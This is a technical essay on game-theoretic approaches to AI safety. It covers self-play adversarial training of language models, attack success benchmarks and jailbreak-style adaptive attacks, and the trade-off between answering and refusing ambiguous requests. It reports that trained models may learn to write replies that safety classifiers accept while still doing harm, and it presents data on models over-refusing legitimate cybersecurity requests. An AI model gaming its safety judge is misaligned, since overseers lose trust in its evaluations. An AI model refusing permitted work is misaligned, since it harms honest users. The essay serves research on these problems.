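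A program relies on a neural network to generalise to positions it has not visited. This works well on average, which is what training optimises for. Suppose the network badly misevaluates a type of position that arises in one self-play game in 10,000. Correcting the error would raise the program's win rate in self-play by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training may put little pressure on the network to correct it. An adversary who can steer every game into such a position benefits from the error every time.

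As the copies in self-play improve, they stop playing in some of the ways an adversary might. For example, a strong player has no reason to make the strange and mostly bad moves that set up a cyclic attack, so the resulting positions become rarer in the training data. Adding known attacks to the data restores some of these positions, but the adversary can then look for another way to cause the same misjudgment, as happened with the defended versions of KataGo. The same problem can arise when developers use self-play to make language models safer.

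The poker programs of 2016 had a related problem, though they did not use neural networks. Their designers removed bet sizes and distinctions between hands before learning began. A player of the Sion–Wolfe game who prepares only for opponents on a grid makes the same error and loses because of it.

### Exploiting weak opponents safely

A best response to a weak opponent can earn more than a maxmin strategy, but it exposes the player to losses if the opponent changes strategy or the player has misread them. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling address this risk by capping how far a strategy's guaranteed payoff may fall below the value of the game. Their algorithm adjusts the cap as the match proceeds, but they proved it safe only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

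A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had conjectured that this was impossible, but they later disproved their conjecture. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) introduced algorithms that let a player risk only what the opponent has already given away. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that an opponent gives something away by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies.

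In the penalty kick from von Stengel's lectures, a right dive by the goalkeeper is a gift because it raises the scoring probability of the striker's maxmin strategy from 2/3 to 0.8, a gain of 2/15. The striker can risk this gain on the next kick by shooting right with probability only 1/15. This strategy scores with probability 0.96 if the goalkeeper dives right again and at least 8/15 otherwise. Over the two kicks, the striker therefore expects at least 0.8 + 8/15 = 4/3 goals, twice the value of the game, even if the goalkeeper first dived right to induce the change in strategy.

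The gift is the amount by which the goalkeeper's choice raised the striker's *expected* payoff, whether or not the first kick went in. A player who risked winnings that came from luck would therefore lose the guarantee. An action that gives a gift can still be a good choice against other strategies. For example, diving right is the best reply to a striker who always shoots right.

In poker, a player sees what the opponent did with one set of cards but not what the opponent would have done with others. The algorithm that Jeary and Turrini describe therefore assumes that the opponent is using the most damaging strategy consistent with the observed play, and counts only the surplus that remains under that assumption as a gift.

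Gifts are impossible in rock-paper-scissors and the two-channel guard game because every action is a best response to the maxmin strategy. A defender who notices that the attacker always picks B therefore cannot safely act on it. This changes with a third channel, C, where an unguarded hit causes a loss of only 0.5. The maxmin strategy still guards A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so an attack on C gives the defender a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.8, a gift of 0.3. In the next round, the defender could guard A with probability 0.725 and C with probability 0.275. The expected loss in that round would be about 0.36 if the attacker chose C again and at most 1.1 otherwise. The expected loss over both rounds would then be at most 1.6, which is the maxmin guarantee for two rounds.

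These algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which no-limit programs lack. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the payoff guaranteed by the program's starting strategy. Their method performed well in simplified poker, but it only ensures that the program becomes no more exploitable than it was at the start. For a program with an exploitability of three big blinds a hand, that limit would be three big blinds a hand.

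Li and Huang accept a small, fixed risk instead of waiting for gifts. Their program identifies actions that the opponent takes clearly more or less often than in equilibrium and builds a cautious model from them. It then calculates a response to an opponent who follows the model part of the time and may do anything the rest of the time. Before using this response, the program measures its exploitability by calculating the best reply to it, and rejects the response if the exploitability exceeds a set limit. An error in the model can therefore reduce the winnings, but it cannot push exploitability above the limit.

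In such games, a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without becoming very exploitable itself. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a response that assumed its model of the opponent was right half the time captured 46 per cent of the possible gain with 6 per cent of the full best response's exploitability. In the guard game, by contrast, a defender who guards B more often to exploit an attacker fixed on B has to accept 46 per cent of the full best response's exploitability for the same share of the gain.

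The final check matters as much as the model. With the same model, a simpler method that mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response reached an exploitability of 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget of 0.15. Li and Huang's program stayed within budget in all 36,000 hands they audited across three games. But the budget applies to each hand, so an opponent who found the most damaging reply could win up to that amount again and again, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's player has an expected payoff of at least the game's value over the whole match.

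Learning about an opponent is also risky, because a program may have to try unusual actions to see how the opponent reacts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the budget to these experiments too, so every strategy the program uses, even one chosen only to gather information, has a guarantee within a fixed amount of the starting strategy's.

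For games that are not zero-sum, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. Like the commitment strategy in the guard game, this approach does not protect against an opponent who is trying to do damage.

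## Language models trained against an attacker

Self-play made Go programs superhuman but left weaknesses that much weaker players could exploit. Developers now use it on language models. One player writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the other learns to answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Self-RedTeam, and proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof is a short application of the maxmin result for zero-sum games. The trained models are far from such an equilibrium, however. They gave harmful replies to between 21 and 54 per cent of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark.

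### The game and its safety theorem

In the idealised game, an attacker writes a prompt and a defender replies. A reward model, a separate neural network that rates text, scores the reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores 0 or more depending on its quality. The defender's payoff is the score and the attacker's is its negative, so the game is zero-sum.

Unlike the defender in the guard game, this one sees the attack before choosing. Its strategy is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over replies to every possible prompt. Here is a version with only two prompts and invented scores:

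| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 0 | −1 |
| **Harmless question** | 0 | 1 |

The defender's maxmin value is 0, because the defender can always refuse and the attacker can always send the harmful request.

Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores zero on every prompt. Their Theorem 1 then follows in four steps.

1. A defender who refuses everything scores 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the maxmin value is at least 0.
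2. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a maxmin strategy. An equilibrium defender therefore expects at least 0 against every attacker strategy.
3. Sending the same prompt every time is an attacker strategy. The defender's expected score is therefore at least 0 on each prompt, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends.
4. An unsafe reply scores −1, so a defender who always gives the same reply to a prompt must give a safe one.

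Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction that an equilibrium defender never replies unsafely. If it did so for some prompt, the attacker could lower the score to −1 by always sending that prompt. The equilibrium score would then have to be −1, because otherwise the attacker would switch to that prompt. But the defender could raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

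The theorem describes an equilibrium without promising that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the bound allows

Satisfying the theorem does not show that an assistant is useful, because a model that refuses everything also satisfies it. In the two-prompt game, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. If the attacker always sends the harmful request, refusal is the best reply, and the attacker cannot push the score below 0 by switching to the harmless question.

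Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, raise a different objection, which is that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. Language models usually draw their replies at random. Suppose a careful answer to some question scores 1 and a dangerous answer scores −1. A defender who gives each answer half the time averages 0 and satisfies the bound. More generally, if safe replies to a prompt score at most *h*, the share *q* of unsafe replies must satisfy

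(1 − *q*)*h* − *q* ≥ 0, which gives *q* ≤ *h*/(1 + *h*).

This limit is one half for *h* = 1 and one fifth for *h* = 0.25. In equilibrium, such a mixture can occur only on prompts that the attacker never sends, because on any other prompt the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe reply.

Wen and colleagues therefore use subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires a best reply to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. They too assume that each prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0, so the best reply scores at least 0. Every reply the defender ever gives must be a best reply, and therefore safe, because dropping a worse reply would raise the average score. This requirement also rules out blanket refusal in the two-prompt game, since answering the harmless question scores 1.

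No ordinary language model meets the requirement exactly, because such models give every possible reply a nonzero probability. Training can only approach subgame perfection, and even a very small probability of an unsafe reply may matter when a user can ask many times.

### The rewards that training used

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards are better at discouraging blanket refusal than the idealised game. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless seed prompt and rewrites it, keeping the harmful intent or making a harmless request look suspicious. A classifier called WildGuard then judges whether the new prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the safety of the reply and another for refusing or answering as the prompt deserves. The attacker receives the opposite. With the amounts set to 1 and 0.5, the values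 that Wen and colleagues use in a similar scheme, the defender's scores are:

| Prompt | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

Every prompt has a reply worth 1.5, so the maxmin value is 1.5. Refusing everything guarantees only 0.5, so its exploitability is 1. Since no reply scores above 1.5, a defender can average 1.5 on a prompt only by giving a reply worth 1.5 every time. With these scores, even an ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out both blanket refusal and occasional unsafe replies. This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 1, but it requires the defender to recognise which prompts the classifier labels harmful.

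Training also gives each player a bonus for following a set format, and gives the attacker a bonus if the rewritten prompt keeps the harmful or harmless label of its seed. These bonuses are not subtracted from the other player's reward, so the complete game is not zero-sum. In Appendix B.1, Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses as constraints. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless prompts. The remaining payoff is zero-sum, and they state that the guarantee applies "verbatim" against attackers that meet the constraints.

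The proof does not apply as written because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. Substituting a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones would repair the proof, but this assumes that the model can tell the two apart. Training also replaces the constraints with finite penalties. The appendix gives an argument that large enough penalties keep the resulting error bounded, but no figure for the bound.

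Another way to handle the bonuses is to treat the game as strategically zero-sum. Each bonus depends only on the seed and on the output of the player who receives it, so subtracting each player's bonus from the other player's payoff leaves best responses unchanged and makes the game zero-sum. If the defender can earn the full score and its own bonus on every prompt, an equilibrium defender gives a correct reply to any prompt that the attacker can send without losing a bonus. These prompts include most of those of interest, since a harmful prompt keeps the label of any harmful seed.

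Neither argument covers the rest of the training. Liu and colleagues penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, add supervised training on ordinary conversations and use a single network for both roles. Sharing a network can weaken the attacker. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 25 per cent of the requests to write an attack when it played both roles, whereas the Qwen models almost never refused.

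### How the trained models performed

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the intended harmful output. The middle column gives results for a version trained with the same kinds of reward and supervised data but on a fixed set of prompts.

| Per cent | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
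| Attack success, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Attack success, HarmBench (precomputed attacks) | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest (plain requests) | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |

Self-RedTeam halved attack success on WildJailbreak while making the model little worse for harmless users, but training without an attacker produced nearly two-thirds of the same improvement. Training with an attacker also used 50 per cent more samples, so the attacker's adaptation may not account for all of the rest. Leaving out the supervised conversations reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 27.2 per cent but cut the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 38 to 21 per cent.

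The improvement was smaller on X-Teaming, an automated test that adapts its attack over several turns of conversation. Liu and colleagues tried ten three-turn attack plans for each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. Attack success fell from 76 to 66 per cent, or from 38 requests to 33. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The drop was clearer for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 88 to 62 per cent.

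Training has not improved these models by the theorem's standard. The benchmark tests used the model's most likely reply, so each prompt had a fixed reply. A single prompt that elicits a harmful reply then reduces the guarantee in the idealised game to −1, its lowest possible value. The guarantee was therefore −1 and exploitability at least 1 both before and after training. Halving the attack success rate still matters against attackers who do not know which prompts work.

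A rival method, LLM-LAT, is an example of how low attack success can be misleading by itself. After Liu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 67.5 to 13.8 per cent, lower than under Self-RedTeam. But the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered also fell, from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent, or one question of 250. It still answered 82.4 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so a developer who measured compliance only on those prompts would have missed most of the problem.

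### Separate attackers

Wen and colleagues use separate networks for the attacker and the defender, because they expect opposing goals to pull a shared network in conflicting directions. They first train the attacker on examples of rewritten prompts, since an ordinary Llama model often refuses to write any. They then improve one player at a time, switching every 15 steps.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use separate networks for the attacker and defender, and deliberately avoid zero-sum rewards. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the defender for answering harmless requests and for "deflecting" harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker received the negative of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The researchers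 consider that task too easy to teach the defender much. The table shows the difference for a harmful request, using invented scores.

| Reply | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In AdvGame, the attacker gains only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The game is not strictly competitive, because the attacker prefers a harmful answer to gibberish while the defender is indifferent between them.

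In the guard game, a change like this could ruin the guarantee of the defender's equilibrium strategy, because that strategy had to keep the attacker indifferent. A defender who sees the prompt before replying doesn't need to keep the attacker indifferent. Giving the best reply to each prompt does at least as well as any other strategy against every attacker, so it secures the maxmin value whatever the attacker wants. Paulus and colleagues similarly observe that their defender's optimum does not depend on the attacker. However, their argument treats the seed prompt as known, while a deployed model sees only the final prompt, which either an honest user or an attacker could have written.

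In theory, then, the attacker's goals do not affect what the defender should learn, but in practice they determine which prompts it learns from. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent, though the attacks were only as varied as if the attacker had used fewer than five of 35 known tactics equally often.

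AdvGame also penalises the defender for departing from its starting model, so the optimal defender keeps some probability on every reply the starting model could give. The protection is weakest where the judge is unsure. With Paulus and colleagues' settings, a judge that prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one 60 per cent of the time reduces the odds of the unsafe reply by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the judge prefers the safe reply 90 per cent of the time, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

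The table compares the systems on Qwen2.5-7B, using each team's own measurements. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest questions answered.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4 / 94.8 | 70.1 / 94.0 | 69.6 / 82.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9 / 96.0 | 44.2 / 90.4 | 41.1 / 82.8 |
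| MAGIC | | 19.8 / 94.5 | |
| AdvGame | | | 8.5 / 81.2 |

MAGIC and AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam here, but the results for other models were more mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 7.6 per cent, but the model's win rate on the general helpfulness test fell from 38 to 31 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame reduced attack success to 6.4 per cent, but the model answered only 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8 per cent before training.

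It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the game. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8 to 12.7 per cent, but the model then answered only 81.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions. The adaptive attacker apparently helped mainly by teaching the defender not to refuse harmless prompts that look suspicious.

In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. Two technical choices had larger effects. Attack success rose to 30.8 per cent when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and to 49.5 per cent when the training examples came from the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions. A variant with individual scores, separate networks and non-zero-sum rewards had an attack success rate of 22.3 per cent, about half of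 Self-RedTeam's 41.1. That comparison does not separate the effect of the rewards from that of using two networks.

### Safe according to whom?

In all these theorems, a safe reply is one that the reward model scores as safe. A defender could therefore be at equilibrium and still do harm in ways that the reward model misses. Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had merely learned to score well on WildGuard. Training with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, improved most of their safety measures further, including those scored by WildGuard. Attack success also fell in tests that used other judges.

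Results from Wen and colleagues are less reassuring. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and its trained versions HarmBench's 320 plain harmful requests and scored the replies in two separate evaluations, one with Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the rewards for MAGIC's training, and one with GPT-4o. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Harmful replies, judged by Qwen3Guard | Harmful replies, judged by GPT-4o |
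|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 82 |
| Self-RedTeam | 15 | 62 |
| MAGIC | 6 | 43 |

The judges flagged almost the same number of harmful replies from the original model but very different numbers from the trained ones. MAGIC roughly halves the number of harmful replies according to GPT-4o, but cuts it by more than 90 per cent according to Qwen3Guard. The evaluations used different software and may have differed in other settings, but one would expect this pattern if training had taught the models to write replies that safety classifiers accept. Self-RedTeam shows the same pattern even though its rewards came from WildGuard, so changing the classifier may not be enough to remove the problem.

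### Why tests overstate the guarantee

A test covers a finite set of prompts, so the defender's lowest score on it is only an upper bound on the score the defender can guarantee over all prompts. Adding prompts can lower this bound but not raise it. Lisý and Bowling's test of poker programs had the same limitation. A benchmark's average score is higher still, because it also counts the prompts that failed as attacks.

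A model that passes every test can still fail against an attacker. Wen and colleagues gave their trained Llama model HarmBench's 320 plain requests, and WildGuard flagged none of the replies as harmful. This result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails on less than about 1 per cent of requests drawn in the same way. But an attacker does not draw requests at random, and the same model failed on 14.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

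Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, suggest measuring a model's distance from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is the best score an opponent could get against the model minus the lowest score an opponent could hold the model to. A small gap would mean that the model is only slightly exploitable, but calculating it requires exact best responses, which nobody can compute over all possible text.

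Blocking one prompt is also weak evidence that a model will block similar ones. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, use the term "fragile safety" for a model that blocks a prompt when many similar prompts would succeed. They propose searching around each prompt for such weaknesses, which gives a better picture of the area searched, but they accept that the whole space of prompts is too large to explore.

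Adaptive attacks use the model's responses to look for its weaknesses, which tightens the upper bound. Paulus and colleagues compared them with precomputed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success in per cent, and its third column covers two separate attacks.

| Defender | Precomputed attacks | Adaptive attacks, readable text | Adaptive attack with access to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
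| Original | 31.6 | 45.0, 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2, 40.3 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2, 10.0 | 25.3 |

Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame's defender to resist readable attacks, and it did so well. It did worst against an attack that had access to its weights and produced unreadable text, a kind of attack it wasn't trained against. That attack's highest success rate was more than five times the rate for precomputed attacks.

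Wen and colleagues ran five adaptive attacks on the same base model. Under the most successful attack, the original model gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of requests, Self-RedTeam to 67 per cent and MAGIC to 55 per cent. Having the original model screen its own replies slightly reduced harmful replies to plain requests, but under the most successful attack the rate was 89 per cent, higher than with no defence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, gave harmful replies to between 35 and 44 per cent of requests under the four attacks the team tried on it.

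The result also depends on the strength of the attack. All three teams ran one of the readable attacks on Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter model and reported success rates of 18.5, 31.9 and 37.2 per cent. Different judges and settings probably explain much of the spread. If the judges are accurate, the highest figure is the tightest lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and a stronger attack could raise it.

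Repeated attempts also raise the attack success rate. Under X-Teaming, 43 per cent of individual attack prompts succeeded against MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender, but at least one of ten strategies worked for 85 per cent of the harmful requests. Tests that use only the model's most likely reply miss the effect of sending the same prompt repeatedly. If a deployed model drew its replies at random and gave a harmful reply to a certain prompt 2 per cent of the time, a user who sent that prompt 100 times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

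## Models of an assistant that cannot tell honest from opposed users

The training games for language models treat each prompt as either harmful or harmless, but a deployed assistant also receives requests that could be either. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the lethal dose of a drug in the same words. The nurse is an honest user, with a legitimate purpose for the information. The poisoner is an opposed user if their preferences are the exact reverse of the assistant's. A worst-case target for such requests has to balance the harm of helping the poisoner against the harm of refusing the nurse.

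### One request, two kinds of user

Here is an illustrative example with invented payoffs for the assistant:

| | Honest user | Opposed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | 1 | −20 |
| **Refuse** | −1 | 0 |

The assistant cannot tell who is asking, so its policy is a single probability *p* of answering. It expects 2*p* − 1 from an honest user and −20*p* from an opposed one. The guarantee is highest where the two are equal:

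2*p* − 1 = −20*p*, which gives *p* = 1/22.

The maxmin policy therefore answers one request in 22 and guarantees −20/22, or about −0.91. Always refusing guarantees −1, so randomising adds very little.

The opponent in this calculation is an imaginary adversary who chooses which kind of user the assistant faces. Honest users do not try to lower the assistant's payoff, but the maxmin policy guards against the case where every user is honest as carefully as the case where every user is opposed.

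A developer who wants the highest expected payoff would instead ask how common opposed users are. If their share is *π*, answering yields 1 − 21*π* on average and refusing yields −1 + *π*. Answering is better when

1 − 21*π* > −1 + *π*, which means *π* < 1/11.

| Share of opposed users | Always answer | Always refuse | Maxmin policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | −1.00 | −0.91 |
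| 1% | 0.79 | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| 1 in 11 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 20% | −3.20 | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| 100% | −20.00 | 0 | −0.91 |

The maxmin policy is the same in every row because its calculation doesn't use the share of opposed users. If one user in a thousand is opposed, the policy scores almost 1.9 lower per request than answering, and nearly all of that loss falls on honest users. Some other policy does better on average at every share except exactly 1 in 11, where all policies are equally good.

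The policy also assumes that each user asks only once. An opposed user who sent the request 22 times, with a new random draw each time, would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. If users can retry without limit, any positive probability of answering has the same effect as always answering. The best guarantee is then −1, from refusing everyone.

### The cost of refusing honest users

Suppose the developer adds 1 to every payoff with an honest user, so that refusing one scores 0 and answering scores 2. The threshold of 1 in 11 stays the same, because both policies gain equally, but the maxmin policy now refuses everyone and guarantees 0. To use a worst-case target, a developer must therefore decide how bad it is to refuse an honest user compared with refusing an opposed one. Setting both at zero, as Liu and colleagues do in their safety theorem, makes blanket refusal a maxmin policy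 whenever every answer could do harm if given to an opposed user.

Refusals also hinder honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition, in which every request had a legitimate purpose. Language models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. The rate was 19.5 per cent for a safety-focused model and 6.6 per cent for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of requests with the same meaning but without such words. Opposed users can avoid these words, so some of the refusals may hinder honest users considerably while giving little protection.

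### When the share is unknown or changes

The main defence of the worst-case target is that nobody knows what share of users are opposed. Opposed users have an incentive to look honest, and a request may be too new for anyone to estimate the share from past misuse.

But a developer may know that the share of opposed users lies within some range, and want the best guarantee over that range. The best policy is to answer everyone if the whole range is below 1 in 11, and to refuse everyone if it is all above. The developer needs the 1-in-22 policy only if the range includes shares on both sides of 1 in 11. A developer who is sure that at most 5 per cent of users are opposed can guarantee −0.05 by answering, which is far better than −0.91. Much of the dispute between worst-case and expected-payoff targets is therefore about which shares of opposed users are plausible.

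The share can also change in response to the policy. Suppose opposed users send 1 per cent of requests while the assistant mostly refuses. Answering then appears worth 0.79 per request. But if news of the change attracts enough opposed users to raise their share to 20 per cent, answering is worth −3.2. The danger would not have shown up in past data, just as a defender who has met only attacks on channel B learns nothing about attacks on A.

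This is a good reason not to treat the share as fixed, but it does not by itself justify the maxmin policy. If the share equals 0.2*p*, for example, the expected payoff is

−1 + 2.2*p* − 4.4*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 0.25. Answering a quarter of requests then yields about −0.73, better than the maxmin policy's −0.91. As with the commitment strategy in the guard game, the improvement depends on predicting how others will react. If the prediction is wrong and every user is opposed, this policy yields −5.

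The threshold also depends on the loss from answering an opposed user. If that loss is *L* instead of 20, the developer should answer only when the share of opposed users is below 2/(*L* + 2). For a loss of a million, this is about one in 500,000. Maximizing expected payoff can therefore mean refusing requests that almost always come from honest people.

Anthropic takes this approach in its published guidelines for its Claude AI models. Under these guidelines, Claude should not give real help towards weapons that could cause mass deaths, even if the user is probably doing legitimate work such as vaccine research. But it also should not refuse a reasonable request because of possible but very unlikely harms. If a user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses, Claude should generally answer unless the context makes the claim implausible or calls for more caution.

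Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a similar weighing for cybersecurity. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction. Because users can lie about their intentions, their framework rates what a response would enable. It estimates the harm from a single response, since a few capable attackers cause much of the damage, but adds up the benefit over all legitimate users. One of its five criteria is how often legitimate users make the request. Developers choose their own tolerance for risk and can average over a response's possible harmful uses or consider only the worst. The framework can miss an attack that someone has divided into many harmless-looking requests.

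### Advice that both sides can read

An assistant could avoid the choice between answering and refusing if it could always find advice that helps only honest users. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, investigate whether this is possible. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics with examples, which a user who wanted to use the tactics could also get by telling the same story.

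Mattsson and colleagues model an attacker and a defender who play a zero-sum game once. Both use the assistant, which tries to help the defender but can only give advice that both can read. The researchers assume a zero-sum game because it gives helpfulness and harmfulness precise meanings, and they don't claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum. Advice is maximally helpful if it always lets the defender compute a maxmin strategy, and maximally harmful if it always lets the attacker compute a minimax strategy, which holds the defender to no more than the value of the game.

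Both players know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find these strategies on their own. Lemma 1 compares how hard it is for the attacker to find a minimax strategy with and without knowing the defender's maxmin strategy.

- Without it, the problem is P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that such problems require many steps in sequence.
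- With it, the problem is in DET, a class of problems that reduce to computing the determinant of a matrix. Many processors working in parallel can solve these quickly.

The lemma covers "generic" games, in which no mixture of *k* actions has more than *k* single actions as best responses. Almost all games are generic.

In the guard game with a third channel, C, where the defender loses 0.5 from an unguarded hit, the attacker can use advice meant for the defender. For example, the assistant might publish the defender's maxmin strategy, which is to guard A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

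1. The attacker calculates the gain from each attack against this strategy. It is 0.8 on A, 0.8 on B and 0.5 on C, so the attacker rules out C.
2. The defender uses both A and B, so the attacker's mixture must make guarding either equally good. As in the two-channel game, solving the equation for this gives a probability of 0.2 for attacking A.

In any generic game, these steps produce as many independent equations as unknowns, so the attacker only has to solve a linear system. The hard part is finding out which actions matter, and the advice reveals that.

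Theorem 2 follows almost immediately. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as every problem in DET, but nothing harder. Under this assumption, three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice lets the defender compute a maxmin strategy in every generic game.
- In at least one such game, the advice does not let the attacker compute a minimax strategy.
- The attacker receives the same advice as the defender, along with everything needed to interpret it.

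If the advice lets the defender find a maxmin strategy, the attacker can find that strategy too, and then use Lemma 1 to compute a minimax strategy. Any two of the conditions are compatible if the attacker cannot solve all these games unaided, because the assistant can advise the defender privately, advise both players or say nothing.

Even when the advice is public, a defender who follows the maxmin strategy gets at least the value of the game, however well the attacker plays. But the defender loses the chance to benefit from the attacker's mistakes. In the three-channel game, the defender now loses 0.8 instead of 0.5 to an attacker who would otherwise have chosen C. People who never read the advice are more exposed, because they face better attackers without having improved their own defense.

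The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but the conflict involves the assistant's advice only if some problems in P are not in DET, which is a conjecture. If the conjecture is false, attackers can find minimax strategies without advice. Even if it is true, an ordinary computer can solve games of moderate size, so the difficulty of finding these strategies without advice matters only in very large games.

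Mattsson and colleagues give another example, which relies instead on the more familiar conjecture that P ≠ NP. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, L and R, and an attacker with half their total strength attacks one target. The stronger side wins. A tie at L is decided at random, but the defender wins a tie at R. If the resources can be divided exactly in half, as strengths of 5, 4 and 1 can, the attacker should attack L two-thirds of the time. If they cannot, as with 5, 4 and 3, the attacker should attack each target half the time. With many resources, finding out whether an equal division exists can be extremely hard. A maxmin strategy for the defender reveals whether one exists, because it uses an equal division whenever there is one.

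### When partial disclosure helps

Mattsson and colleagues also consider players who lack information instead of computing power. In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If the assistant tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always goes there, meets the attacker half the time, and gets 3/4 on average. If it tells both, they always share the treasure and get 1/2 each, the same as without advice.

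In another example, with four equally likely states, partial disclosure helps the defender as much as private advice would. The defender receives 1 or 0, and the attacker receives the rest.

| State | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | The defender gets 1 by choosing the bottom row |
| 2 | The defender gets 1 by choosing the top row |
| 3 | The attacker gets 1 by choosing the left column |
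| 4 | The attacker gets 1 by choosing the right column |

Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If the assistant always reveals the state, the defender wins in states 1 and 2 and the attacker wins in states 3 and 4, so each still expects 1/2. But if the assistant reveals only states 1 and 2, the defender wins in those and half the time in the others, for an average of 3/4. The attacker learns from the assistant's silence that the state is 3 or 4, but not which column to choose. If the assistant reveals only states 3 and 4, the defender's average falls to 1/4.

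This works because different facts matter to the two players. The assistant must know which facts are useful to each player, and finding the best public disclosure can be computationally hard even in a restricted class of security games.

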